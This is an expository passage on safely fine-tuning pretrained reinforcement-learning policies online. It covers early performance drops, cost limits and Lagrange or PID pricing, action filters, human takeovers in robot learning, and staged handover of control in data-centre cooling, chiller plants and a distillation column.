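Anchoring didn't help everywhere. On the door task, ANCHOR's success rate fell from 26% to zero before recovering, and every other method also fell to zero at some point. In a task where a robot hand must pick up and move a ball, the pretrained policy almost never succeeded, and no method made progress. In a larger maze, ANCHOR finished below its starting level even though the anchor remained throughout fine-tuning. On a football task with a different type of policy, the early drop was 21 points with an anchor and 18 without, although final success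 rose from 8% to 40%.

These exceptions suggest that an anchor is useful mainly when the pretrained policy is worth preserving. Cho and colleagues tested this with pretrained policies of different quality and found that the anchor clearly reduced the drop for strong policies but made less difference for weak ones. A strong anchor also limits how much a weak policy can improve. If the pretrained policy succeeds in 30% of attempts and the best possible policy succeeds in all of them, staying close to the pretrained one keeps the success rate about 70 percentage points below the best possible for as long as the anchor is in place.

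### A safe start against a high finish

Reducing the anchor penalty linearly is meant to allow both a safe start and high final performance. When Cho and colleagues kept the penalty at its initial strength throughout, it suppressed the early collapse but limited later improvement, especially where the pretrained policy was weak. When they removed it from the beginning, performance dropped sharply early on in all three tasks in that comparison.

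A cloning penalty gave a similar result. On the pen task, a strong permanent penalty for departing from logged actions limited the drop to 7 points, half of ANCHOR's, but final success was 93% instead of 100%. On kitchen-partial, success with the same penalty dropped by 22 points and ended at 57%. When the penalty declined to zero, the drop was 11 points and final success was 99%.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off over a much wider range of tasks. The next table covers the 32 combinations of log, task and pretraining method in which the pretrained policy clearly outperformed the log. Scores run from about 0 for a very poor policy to about 100 for an expert or for success in every attempt. The drop and the gains are relative to the better of the pretrained policy and the log. "Offline penalty" means keeping the pessimism or cloning penalty from pretraining.

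| Fine-tuning method | Worst drop in first 50,000 steps | Best gain within 50,000 steps | Best gain within 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 35 | 17 | 43 |
| Warm-up of 5,000 steps | 33 | 17 | 47 |
| Replay, half of each batch | 29 | 16 | 42 |
| Offline penalty | 16 | 13 | 32 |
| Offline penalty and replay | 7 | 13 | 27 |
| Replay with untrained networks | 62 | −3 | 40 |

The combination of the offline penalty and replay had by far the smallest drop. Its best gain in the first 50,000 steps was only 4 points below that of the warm-up, but by 500,000 steps the gap had grown to 20 points. These results suggest using strong protection against drops at the start and weakening it later, although Li and colleagues didn't test such a schedule. Results also varied greatly between runs and settings, with a standard deviation often about as large as the average.

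### Does a warm-up prevent the drop?

Zhou and colleagues and Cho and colleagues seem to disagree about how much a warm-up helps. Zhou and colleagues tested WSRL on six tasks, every 2,000 steps for the first 50,000 steps. They report that performance dipped briefly after the warm-up, then recovered much faster than with CQL or Cal-QL. Cho and colleagues varied the length of the warm-up on four tasks and found that warming up didn't reliably prevent a collapse in performance.

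Both groups saw a drop, so they disagree largely about whether its depth or the later recovery matters more. In Cho and colleagues' own runs on kitchen-partial, WSRL's success rate fell by 68 points but ended at 93%, which fits Zhou and colleagues' account that performance dips but the policy keeps its skill.

The experiments also differ in their settings. Besides using larger batches, Cho and colleagues pretrained the robot-hand policies for twice as long. Some of Zhou and colleagues' additional experiments may have allowed kitchen episodes of 1,000 steps instead of 280. All the main methods in Cho and colleagues' comparison, including ANCHOR, began with a 5,000-step warm-up, so the comparison shows that a warm-up isn't sufficient but can't measure how much it contributed.

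Li and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning the same policies with and without a warm-up. As the table shows, the warm-up reduced the average early drop from 35 to 33 points and raised the best later gain from 43 to 47. Both differences are small compared with the variation between settings. A warm-up may be worthwhile for a robot that can fail and try again, but it is poor protection when the drop itself does damage.

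### Protecting the stronger of policy and log

No single method worked best on every task in these experiments. Li and colleagues suggest choosing a method by comparing the pretrained policy with the logged runs. If the policy scores higher than the average logged run, fine-tuning should preserve the policy's behaviour. If the log contains better behaviour than the policy learned, fine-tuning should keep using the log. If the two are about equal, both approaches should work about equally well.

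The better remedy can differ between policies pretrained on the same log. On kitchen-partial, the recorded runs scored 59 on average. A policy pretrained with Cal-QL scored 76, so under the rule, protecting the policy is the better choice. A policy pretrained with ReBRAC on the same data scored only 13, so replay is the better choice. In the ball-moving task where ANCHOR failed, all 36 recorded runs succeeded, but none of the pretrained policies succeeded more than about 1% of the time, so they had almost no performance to protect.

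Li and colleagues tested the rule on 21 combinations of log and task, each with three pretraining methods, and ran each of the 63 resulting settings with ten random seeds. They used either a warm-up or the offline penalty to protect the policy. To protect the log's contribution, they used replay with either the pretrained networks or untrained ones. They then compared the better method from each pair by performance near the end of fine-tuning.

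| Better before fine-tuning | Protecting the policy won | No clear difference | Using the log won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy (32 settings) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal (8 settings) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Log (23 settings) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction held in 45 of the 63 settings, or 71%. In 3 settings the result was the opposite of the prediction, and in the other 15 the mismatch was milder, such as no clear difference where the rule had predicted a winner. Always protecting the policy would have been the right choice in 27 settings and the worse choice in 25, so the rule is considerably better than a fixed choice.

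The rule works much less well when the policy and the log have similar scores. Li and colleagues treated scores within 5 points of each other as about equal. With a margin of 10 points, 23 settings counted as about equal and the number of correct predictions dropped to 37.

Applying it on a real system also requires a score from running the pretrained policy. A simulator provides one without risk, but on a plant the frozen policy would have to run for a while first, as it does during a warm-up. The critic's estimates are a poor substitute. When Li and colleagues classified the settings by those estimates instead of by measured returns, 51% of the predictions were correct and 30% were the opposite of the result.

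The rule is also of little use for the start of deployment, because it predicts which approach performs better after hundreds of thousands of steps. Where the pretrained policy was stronger, a warm-up gave better final results than the offline penalty in 27 of 32 settings, although the penalty more than halved the average early drop. An operator who needs to avoid poor early performance might reasonably choose the penalty, even though its final results were usually worse.

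### Simulated robots, average scores and uncounted harm

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots that are reset after each attempt and usually face no reality gap. The peg-insertion and pipe-assembly experiments are exceptions, but they involve single arms on short tasks. Cho and colleagues didn't test ANCHOR with hard safety limits, changing conditions or incomplete observations, all of which are common in industrial plants.

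In a plant with one action every five minutes, an anchor that lasts 160,000 steps would stay in place for about a year and a half. An engineer would have to set a new schedule, and none of these experiments shows how to choose one.

Averages over random seeds can hide complete failures. On the door task, WSRL's final success rate was 80% with a standard error of 20 points over five runs, which is possible only if four runs ended near 100% and one near zero. Cal-QL's 19%, with a standard error of 19, means one run succeeded and four failed. An operator who launches a policy gets one run, so the chance of a failed run matters more than the average. Five runs are also too few to detect rare collapses. If one training run in five collapses, a set of five runs will contain no collapses a third of the time.

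Success rates also don't measure safety violations. A policy could keep its 70% success rate throughout fine-tuning while pressing harder on everything it touched. The penalties in Cal-QL and ANCHOR don't depend on any limit on force, temperature or speed, so they can prevent such a change only indirectly, by keeping the critic's scores or the policy close to where they started.

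## Keeping within safety limits while the policy learns

A limit d on average total cost, like the one used when training in simulators, can also apply while a policy learns on the live system. The cost might be the number of steps in which a robot arm touches an obstacle.

### A price on cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy solves

$$\max_\pi R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d,$$

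where R(π) is the expected return and C(π) the expected total cost of an episode. Many methods turn the limit into a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy maximises R(π) − λC(π), and after each round of experience the price changes to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where α sets the size of the change. Cost becomes more expensive while the policy exceeds the limit and cheaper while it stays below.

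Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, for a return of 130 and a cost of 50, or carefully, for a return of 100 and a cost of 10. The cost limit is 20. Careful driving scores higher once λ exceeds 0.75. If λ starts at 0 and α is 0.01, the robot drives fast for three rounds before λ reaches 0.9. Careful driving then lowers λ by 0.1 per round until the robot drives fast again. In the long run it drives fast in one round out of four, so its average cost is 20. Real policies can also choose speeds in between, which makes the swings smaller, but λ still rises only after the cost has occurred.

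A limit on expected cost also permits accidents if they are rare enough. If a collision costs 100 and nothing else costs anything, a limit of 20 allows a collision in one episode out of five. Most methods also discount later costs, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts 5% as much as one at the start. The guarantee in SPiDR, the method that penalises disagreement among simulators, has the same weakness.

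The stricter alternative is to apply the limit to every state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines a function h(s) that is positive whenever state s breaks the limit, and requires h(s) ≤ 0. This rules out even a single accident, provided that the policy can predict which actions lead to one.

### Why a policy that was safe offline can break its limit

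The policy's cost can't be measured by running it during offline training, so the multiplier has to be adjusted using an estimate. This estimate comes from a second critic, which predicts future cost instead of future reward. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual estimates as highly unstable.

*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) explains why this critic is often wrong. Most steps in a typical log are safe and have zero cost, so the critic predicts very low costs for almost all logged actions. Pessimistic training then raises the predicted cost of actions outside the log. As a result, the critic learns to separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones rather than safe actions from dangerous ones.

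They checked this by ranking actions by the critic's predicted cost and comparing the ranking with costs measured in simulation. On CarRun, a driving task, the rank correlation was −0.43 for situations from the log and −0.24 for random ones. On BallCircle, where a ball has to circle without crossing a boundary, the correlations were 0.17 and −0.25. In the three comparisons with negative correlations, the critic tended to predict higher costs for actions that had lower costs in simulation.

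The multiplier can be just as far off. On BallCircle, one offline method finished with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. Starting at 1,500 would penalize even a tiny cost so heavily that the policy would hardly explore. Starting at 0 leaves cost unpenalized until violations have raised the multiplier.

### Marvel: correcting the cost critic and the price

Marvel, a method from Chen and colleagues, makes corrections before and during fine-tuning. Before the policy acts, it retrains the reward and cost critics on the log without the pessimism penalty, while keeping the policy frozen. This raised the cost critic's rank correlation from 0.17 to 0.83 on logged situations in BallCircle. On random situations in CarRun, the correlation reached only 0.13, so the log was still little help with unfamiliar states.

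During fine-tuning, Marvel sets the price with a PID controller, a standard device in industrial control:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_p\,e+I+K_d\,D\big).$$

Here e is the recent excess over the limit, I is the accumulated excess, and D is the recent rise in cost (zero if cost is falling). The penalty can therefore rise quickly when cost jumps, before the excess accumulates. The weights K_p and K_d and the rate at which I accumulates also adapt, so the controller acts strongly when cost is far above the limit and more gently near it.

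The table shows average costs in simulation, with a limit of 20 and five runs per task. "Early" is one-fifth of the way through fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained networks but does not correct the critics.

| Task | Pretrained | Plain, early | Plain, end | Marvel, early | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 11.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| BallRun | 3.0 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
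| CarCircle | 14.0 | 71.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 17.0 | 180.5 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| CarRun | 72.0 | 64.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| CarRun, different pretraining | 17.0 | 38.1 | 50.1 | 60.0 | 19.2 |

Four policies that had met the safety limit exceeded it after plain fine-tuning. On BallCircle, the policy became too cautious instead, with zero safety cost but a return that fell from 166 to 55. Plain fine-tuning also used Marvel's controller to set the multiplier, so a better multiplier alone doesn't solve the problem.

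Marvel did much better, but the table doesn't cover the start of deployment. With three episodes per update, the "early" measurement on most tasks comes after 300 episodes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cost may spike when fine-tuning starts, before the controller brings it down. In the last row, Marvel's cost was still three times the limit at the early measurement.

An average just below 20 can also include many episodes above 20. When Chen and colleagues used a controller with fixed weights, the average cost was close to the limit, but individual measurements were often well above it. Marvel reduced these swings, but it is still mainly a way to learn quickly while using up the permitted cost, which suits a fuel budget better than a ban on collisions.

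### FOSP: keeping the old policy as a second opinion

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, fine-tuned robot policies that see only camera images, or images and the position of the gripper. Their system learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state, reward and cost of an action. It also estimates u(s), the probability of continuing from state s without a violation. Online training favours actions with a high value of

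$$u(s)\,\beta_1A_r(s,a)-\big(1-u(s)\big)\,\beta_2A_c(s,a),$$

where A_r and A_c measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's usual choice, and β₁ and β₂ are fixed weights. Where a violation is unlikely, the policy mainly pursues reward. Where one is likely, it mainly tries to reduce cost.

FOSP freezes the pretrained policy and trains a new one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and FOSP picks one at random, with better odds for the action with more predicted reward and less predicted cost. Dodeja and colleagues' method also chooses between an old policy and a new one, but compares them only by reward. Neither selection rule forbids dangerous actions. In FOSP, a high enough predicted reward can outweigh the predicted cost.

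On five simulated navigation tasks, the average cost fell from 7.6 before fine-tuning to 0.5 after half a million live steps. Cao and colleagues also tested the method on a physical arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The obstacles and targets differed from those in the log. The table shows total results across three tasks, with 20 tests each.

| Stage | Reached the target | Hit an obstacle |
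|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| During fine-tuning | 24 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| After fine-tuning | 35 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

Collisions didn't rise when learning began. But a policy trained to avoid obstacles hit one in more than half of its first tests in new scenes, and after fine-tuning it still did so in 23% of tests (95% interval about 14% to 35%). Operators who can't accept collisions would need a stricter method.

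### Learning from logs without accidents

Cao and colleagues also varied the mix of safe and unsafe runs in the log. Policies trained on mostly safe data earned high rewards but often broke the limits, because the world model couldn't predict costs accurately.

The log of a carefully run plant may contain no violations. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that such a log can still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, if people stop a robot whenever it is about to hit something, the last recorded state shows the robot moving towards an obstacle, but it is recorded as safe because the robot hasn't touched the obstacle yet.

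Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from the logs of 17 simulated tasks. None of the six existing methods they tried met the safety threshold on more than three tasks. Their method, PROCO, uses a language model to turn a written description of the limit into a program that flags unsafe states, with some margin. A dynamics model learned from the logs then simulates a few steps ahead to produce the missing examples of violations.

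Adding PROCO to three of the existing methods raised the number of safe tasks from 2 to 8, from 1 to 12 and from 0 to 15. For the third method, the average return fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale set by the best and worst runs in the log, so some of the extra safety probably came from doing less of the task. PROCO also needed up to 100 unsafe examples to check the program. The tests used policies trained offline, so they are evidence only about a safer starting point, not about online learning.

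### Action filters and recovery policies

An action filter checks each proposed action before it reaches the machine and replaces it if it is too dangerous. The filter has to act while the machine can still stay within its safety limits. For example, a cart moving at 2 m/s with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second needs 1 metre to stop. If the filter only starts braking when the cart is 0.8 metres from a wall, the cart will hit the wall.

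The filter therefore has to keep the machine among the feasible states, from which some sequence of actions stays within the limits indefinitely. Engineers can define these states through the value

$$V_h(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t),$$

which is the worst breach on the safest possible course from state s. If V_h(s) is zero or less, a safe course exists. The filter lets an action through only if the state it leads to is also feasible. Otherwise it substitutes an action that keeps a safe course open.

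A safety filter needs a complete statement of the limits, accurate sensor readings, a model of how the machine responds, and a backup controller that can carry out the safe course. If all of these are right and the machine starts in a state from which it can stay within the limits, no action the learning policy proposes can break them. This is a major advantage during fine-tuning, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the policy and so holds after every update.

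The filter depends on an accurate model of the cart. If the floor is slippery and the cart can slow by only 1.5 m/s every second, it needs 1.33 metres to stop. A filter that starts braking 1 metre from the wall will let the cart hit it at 1 m/s. Wear, a heavier load or a limit that nobody wrote down can cause the same kind of failure.

Xue and colleagues prove that their method identifies all infeasible states if the real machine's behaviour always falls within the range predicted by a set of learned models, and if every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. They say the first condition rarely holds in practice. In their weaker result, the safety estimate becomes less reliable as the model's error grows and as it predicts more steps ahead. Flagging states near the limit as unsafe helps because the model then doesn't have to predict as far ahead.

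When Luo and colleagues' method searches for actions to control the chiller plant, it works like a simple filter, discarding those that the critic predicts will break a limit. It relies on this learned prediction instead of a proven model, so it can't guarantee that the plant will stay within its limits.

A recovery policy also relies on a learned prediction. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for real robots, a task policy is fine-tuned online under the rule

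$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if its predicted cost is at most }\varepsilon,\\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A separate policy supplies the recovery action a_rec, and the threshold ε sets how much predicted cost is acceptable. This avoids having to calculate the feasible states, but it works only if the warning comes early enough and the recovery policy can handle the situation. Fine-tuning can also make missed warnings more common. It trains the task policy to increase reward using actions that pass the check, which may shift the policy toward dangerous actions whose predicted cost is too low.

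Cao and colleagues included an earlier method of this kind, Recovery RL, in their simulated comparison. Before online fine-tuning, its average cost was 18.1, more than twice FOSP's, and on one task it was 53.2. After fine-tuning, its average cost was 0.9, but its return was less than half of FOSP's.

### People who take over

A person can recognise dangers that a cost function leaves out, which is why test vehicles carry safety drivers. In robot learning, an operator watches the policy, takes control when necessary, and then hands it back. These takeovers protect the robot and provide training data.

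*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) froze a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, then trained a small network to adjust its actions. The physical tasks were plugging in a phone charger, hanging a snack packet on a rack and aligning a cloth with a frame; a fourth task, placing a bowl, was simulated. The comparison method, RLT, also learns on top of the frozen model but uses corrections differently.

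Each physical task had 20 episodes of corrections collected in advance and 70 online episodes. The success rates come from 60 attempts without human help. For the charger and the cloth, the rates cover only the final, most precise phase. "Human control" is the share of online training steps during which the operator was in charge.

| Task | Success before | Success, BEE | Success, RLT | Human control, BEE | Human control, RLT |
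|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charger | 90% | 100% | 58% | 12% | 23% |
| Snack packet | 0% | 85% | 22% | 17% | 62% |
| Cloth | 37% | 90% | 73% | 65% | 85% |
| Bowl (simulated) | 28% | 90% | 77% | 27% | 26% |

Human supervision didn't prevent a loss of performance. With RLT, the success rate fell from 90% to 58%, and reaching 97% took about three times as much online data as with BEE. BEE regained the original 90% within the first few episodes. RLT's movements were also visibly jittery early in training, while BEE's were smooth from the start.

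The takeover rates are averages over all of training, so they don't show how quickly the operators could step back. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tracked takeovers by episode on eight physical tasks. Under its rules, the operator controlled the first three to five episodes completely. On a bin-closing task, the paper's method, SiLRI, was working without help after about 10 minutes. After 15 minutes, it reached 90% success in opening a cabinet, and after an hour, 100% in hanging a decorative knot on a hook.

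That decline doesn't always happen. When Zhao, Yan and colleagues tried SiLRI on the snack and bowl tasks, the operator had to stay in control more than 90% of the time and the policy never succeeded. SiLRI trains its policy from scratch, and these tasks were too long for it to learn within the available episodes.

The best time for an operator to take over can also differ for learning and for safety. The BEE operators took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from. Under the SiLRI rules, operators had to leave the robot alone after its first severe deviation and let the attempt time out, intervening earlier only if it went wrong twice in the same place, because correcting every small mistake had made policies too reliant on help. Limits on where the arm could move provided the protection in the meantime. Neither team reports collisions or contact forces, and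 a low takeover rate is weak evidence of safety, since an operator who reacts too late also has a low rate.

### How corrections become training data

BEE and SiLRI keep two stores of data. One holds every live step, whoever was in control, and the other holds only human actions. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store. If the operator controls 12% of live steps, human actions make up about 56% of a batch. This gives more weight to rare successes, but also to the operator's mistakes.

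Simple imitation is especially vulnerable to poor corrections. On the phone-charger task, Zhao, Yan and colleagues used DAgger to train a policy to copy the corrections, and its success rate fell from 90% to 63%. In SiLRI's knot task, HG-DAgger, a version in which the operator decides when to intervene, did well at first, but its success rate fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. The knot is flexible and the hook is small, so even the operator often needed several tries.

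Both teams therefore make the policy follow people closely only where people act consistently. SiLRI measures consistency separately for each state. BEE also measures it for each part of the movement, and requires

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\le\varepsilon.$$

D is the number of action components (such as joint movements), a_i is the policy's choice for component i, â_i is the predicted human correction, and σ_i is how much such corrections usually vary. If corrections vary three times as much for one joint as for another, the same deviation from the predicted correction counts a ninth as much for the first joint. Elsewhere, the policy can improve on the operator by following the critic.

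This doesn't help if people are consistently wrong, as they can be just after taking over a complicated robot. *ROVE* (2026) studied a humanoid that had to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. The operator, wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment, first had to match the robot's posture. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hands back before making progress. Policies that imitated all of these actions became hesitant too and did worse than policies trained only on the original demonstrations.

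ROVE divides each takeover into an initial period of adjustment and the recovery that follows. It places a large penalty at the end of the adjustment so that the critic doesn't learn to treat the fumbling as part of a good recovery. The policy then learns from the critic which actions to favour. Over three rounds of live trials and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

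Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced whiteboard success from 80% to 50%. But that test also made the critic look further ahead, and that change alone had reduced success to 65%. The wrong label therefore accounts for at most the other 15 points, which is three successes in 20 attempts and could easily be chance.

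## Staged handover in cooling and chemical plants

Cooling and chemical plants run day and night, so nobody can check each new setting for months on end the way an operator can watch every attempt a robot arm makes during an hour of training. Plant engineers therefore often use staged autonomy, which means expanding a policy's authority in steps, each with a condition to meet. The policy first runs in parallel with the old controller, without affecting the plant. It then provides recommendations to the operators, takes direct control within tight limits, and finally gets wider limits.

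### What each step can reveal

In parallel running, or shadow mode, the policy receives live sensor readings and computes an action, which the software records but does not carry out. Ali, Rehman and colleagues have run a policy this way on 104 cooling units in a hotel since September 2026 (*From Data to Valves*, 2026). Every five minutes, the policy computes how far to open each unit's chilled-water valve.

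The parallel run revealed several problems without affecting the guests. The policy generally proposed wider openings in warmer rooms, as it should, but its proposals jumped between extremes on a type of room unit missing from its training data. In that data, the fans in the room units were always on, whereas 23% of the live readings came from units with the fan off. Because of a faulty meter, nobody could yet calculate the energy use.

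Parallel running can't show what the policy's own actions would do. Suppose the old controller holds a valve 40% open and the room stays at 22°C, while the policy keeps proposing 30%. If the valve were at 30%, the room might warm to 24°C, and the policy would have to respond to a temperature that never occurs in the parallel run. The policy's mistakes also can't build on each other during the parallel run, because the old controller keeps the plant in familiar states.

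A safety limit can hide how far the policy would move from the old controller's settings. In the hotel, software keeps each proposal within 10 percentage points of the last command the valve received. During the parallel run, that command comes from the old controller, so the recorded proposals always stay close to the old controller's settings. Once the policy is in charge, the limit applies to its own last command, so it could move a valve from 40% to 90% in five changes.

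Ali and colleagues conclude that their evidence supports letting the policy take control, but that only a live trial can show whether it beats the old controller. Under their rules, a unit can qualify for control after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or if an operator approves. The software demotes the unit if the measured rate reaches 60%. These conditions are loose, since five hours is only 60 decisions and may not include a hot afternoon. The building accepts commands only after a separate setting marks the unit as live. The planned next step is a trial in which the two controllers alternate days.

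When a policy advises operators, the trial shows how the plant responds to the actions they accept, and experienced staff can explain which recommendations look wrong. But if they reject the strangest tenth of the recommendations, those actions remain untested, and the policy would carry them out under direct control.

Under direct control, the policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so this stage is the first real test of whether its errors compound. Tight limits reduce the possible damage but also narrow the test. A policy that has performed well with chilled water between 43 and 45°F has not been tested live at 50°F. Each time operators widen the limits, the policy again moves from offline training to live control for the newly permitted actions. The rarer the events operators fear, the more live operation the policy needs before each widening.

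### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they found that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres.

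Every five minutes, the system searches for the permitted actions with the lowest predicted energy use, as the chiller-plant policy does. Gamble and Gao name eight safeguards:

- continuous monitoring for broken safety limits
- automatic transfer to a neutral state if the system breaks one
- smooth transfers, to prevent sudden changes in the plant
- two checks of every action, one against the operators' list of limits and one by the local control system
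- constant communication between the cloud software and the plant
- uncertainty estimates, which rule out actions with low confidence
- rules and heuristics as a backup
- a human override that takes priority over any action from the system

They don't report how often any of these safeguards intervened, which would be more direct evidence of a safe handover than the energy savings. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

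Energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger savings to additional data, as the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Their comparison can't rule out other causes, because its baseline is past performance instead of an old controller running over the same months.

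The published figure is also a trailing twelve-month average. If that average included months before direct control, it would have improved as those months dropped out, even if the policy had stayed the same. It would also hide a bad first week.

It is unclear whether this system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't include it among confirmed cases, because it requires a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, which plans actions using a model of the plant. Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, which is some evidence that it does. The distinction matters little for the handover, since either kind of controller can act on a wrong prediction.

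### DeepMind and Trane: alternating days

Luo and colleagues ran their chiller-plant trials for DeepMind and Google with Trane, which supplies building controls. Each trial lasted three months. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

The learned policy and the old rules alternated daily so that both would face similar weather and demand. The researchers also grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group. They left out the first two hours after every changeover so that one controller's actions wouldn't affect the other's score. This makes the comparison of energy use fairer, but it excludes the period when problems from a bad handover would appear.

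The policy used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The survey assigns the 13% to the mixed-use complex, based on the order in which the paper lists the sites. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials, so those rules were probably a stronger baseline than an average plant's would be.

#### A model that ignored its own actions

Early versions of the critic predicted energy use well, but their predictions hardly depended on the actions. The logged settings varied so little that weather and load were enough to make good predictions. A policy that searches for the best action compares the predicted energy use of each candidate, so it has no basis for choosing if the critic predicts 400 kW for all of them.

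Ordinary prediction error couldn't reveal this problem, so the team tested how the predictions responded to changes in a single action. For example, they took a recorded state with the chillers set to 42°F, raised and lowered the setpoint by half a degree, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. Another test varied the number of chillers. Two chillers use more power than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons.

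Engineers and historical data supplied a few dozen such relationships. The team combined the tests into one score,

$$\text{score}=\mathbb E_{r}\,\mathbb E_{d}\left[\frac{\big|\Delta^{\text{predicted}}_{d,r}-\Delta^{\text{expected}}_{d,r}\big|}{n_r}\right],$$

where r is a relationship, d is a recorded state, Δ is the change that follows from altering the action, and n_r puts the different relationships on a common scale. A lower score is better. This score became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model. It can detect a model that contradicts what engineers already know, but it can't confirm that a strategy nobody has tried will work.

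The team cut the critic's sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and gave different predictions separate parts of the network, so that the critic would use the actions. Some of these changes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted this because the critic modelled the effects of actions better.

#### Too little data and badly stated limits

The facility manager expected the policy to match the old rules within a few weeks, but the policy was in control only on alternate days, which limited the data it could collect. At about 300 samples per day in control, three weeks would yield only about 3,000. The policy also explored, trying promising but uncertain actions in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times on each day in control.

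The 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings also caused problems. Managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in a form that software could apply. Some limits contradicted each other, so at times no action was permitted and control returned to the old rules. In other cases, the researchers found that the limits barred the policy from actions that were being taken under the old rules, so they worked with Trane to relax those limits. Some sensors also reported in different units from the limits that applied to them.

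One useful behavior the policy learned could break a temperature limit if a sensor was recalibrated. The main supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, but a chiller's sensor could read 2°F higher than the main one. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F in the main supply. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting could send 47°F water into the building until the policy adapted.

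The policy had 12 actions, but its authority was limited. Fixed rules set how many chillers ran, because each chiller had to wait two hours before switching again and the critic's predictions covered only the next 15 minutes. The policy's settings took effect only after an operator turned on a switch. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, and either company could stop the policy manually.

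#### Violations and growing savings

Luo and colleagues report that, in one of the trials, the policy kept sensor readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Since the old rules also broke some limits, they are a more informative baseline than zero violations. But because the engineers revised limits along the way, a reading that counted as a violation early in the trial may not have counted as one later. Similar average rates also don't show whether the violations were equally severe, or whether most of the policy's violations came in its first days.

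The savings grew during one trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that the critic improved with more data, that software fixes helped, or that autumn weather left more room for savings. They couldn't separate these causes because testing each one would have required running different versions side by side for long periods.

The weather could explain a good deal of the growth in savings. The policy saved more when the air was cool and the load was low, and the published breakdown by weather runs from mid-July to the start of November. Sorting the hours by temperature makes the comparison between the two controllers fair, but July and October still have different mixes of hot and mild hours. For example, a policy that always saves 5% in hot hours and 15% in mild ones would save 7.5% overall if three-quarters of the hours were hot, and 12.5% if three-quarters were mild. A trial that ends in autumn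 could therefore overstate the savings for a whole year.

### Yokogawa and the distillation column

A press release from Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, describes a similar handover at a chemical plant that then belonged to JSR and is now part of ENEOS Materials. One of the plant's distillation columns separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Rain and sudden temperature changes disturb the process. Conventional automation couldn't keep the liquid at the right level while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

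The policy first learned in a simulator built from the plant's design information. It needed about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president. The team then ran the policy on past operating data to check whether it was stable and how it would have responded to earlier problems. Finally, they checked it on real-time data, and one criterion was whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

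According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators first entered the policy's valve settings into the control system themselves. The policy then took direct control, with the plant's existing interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) still in place. The project lasted about 18 months, and the first period of direct control took up only the last five weeks, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

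During those 35 days, the column made only products that met the required standard, and the companies say it needed essentially no human intervention. The operators were nervous at first because the policy moved the valves in ways they hadn't considered. Several phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it.

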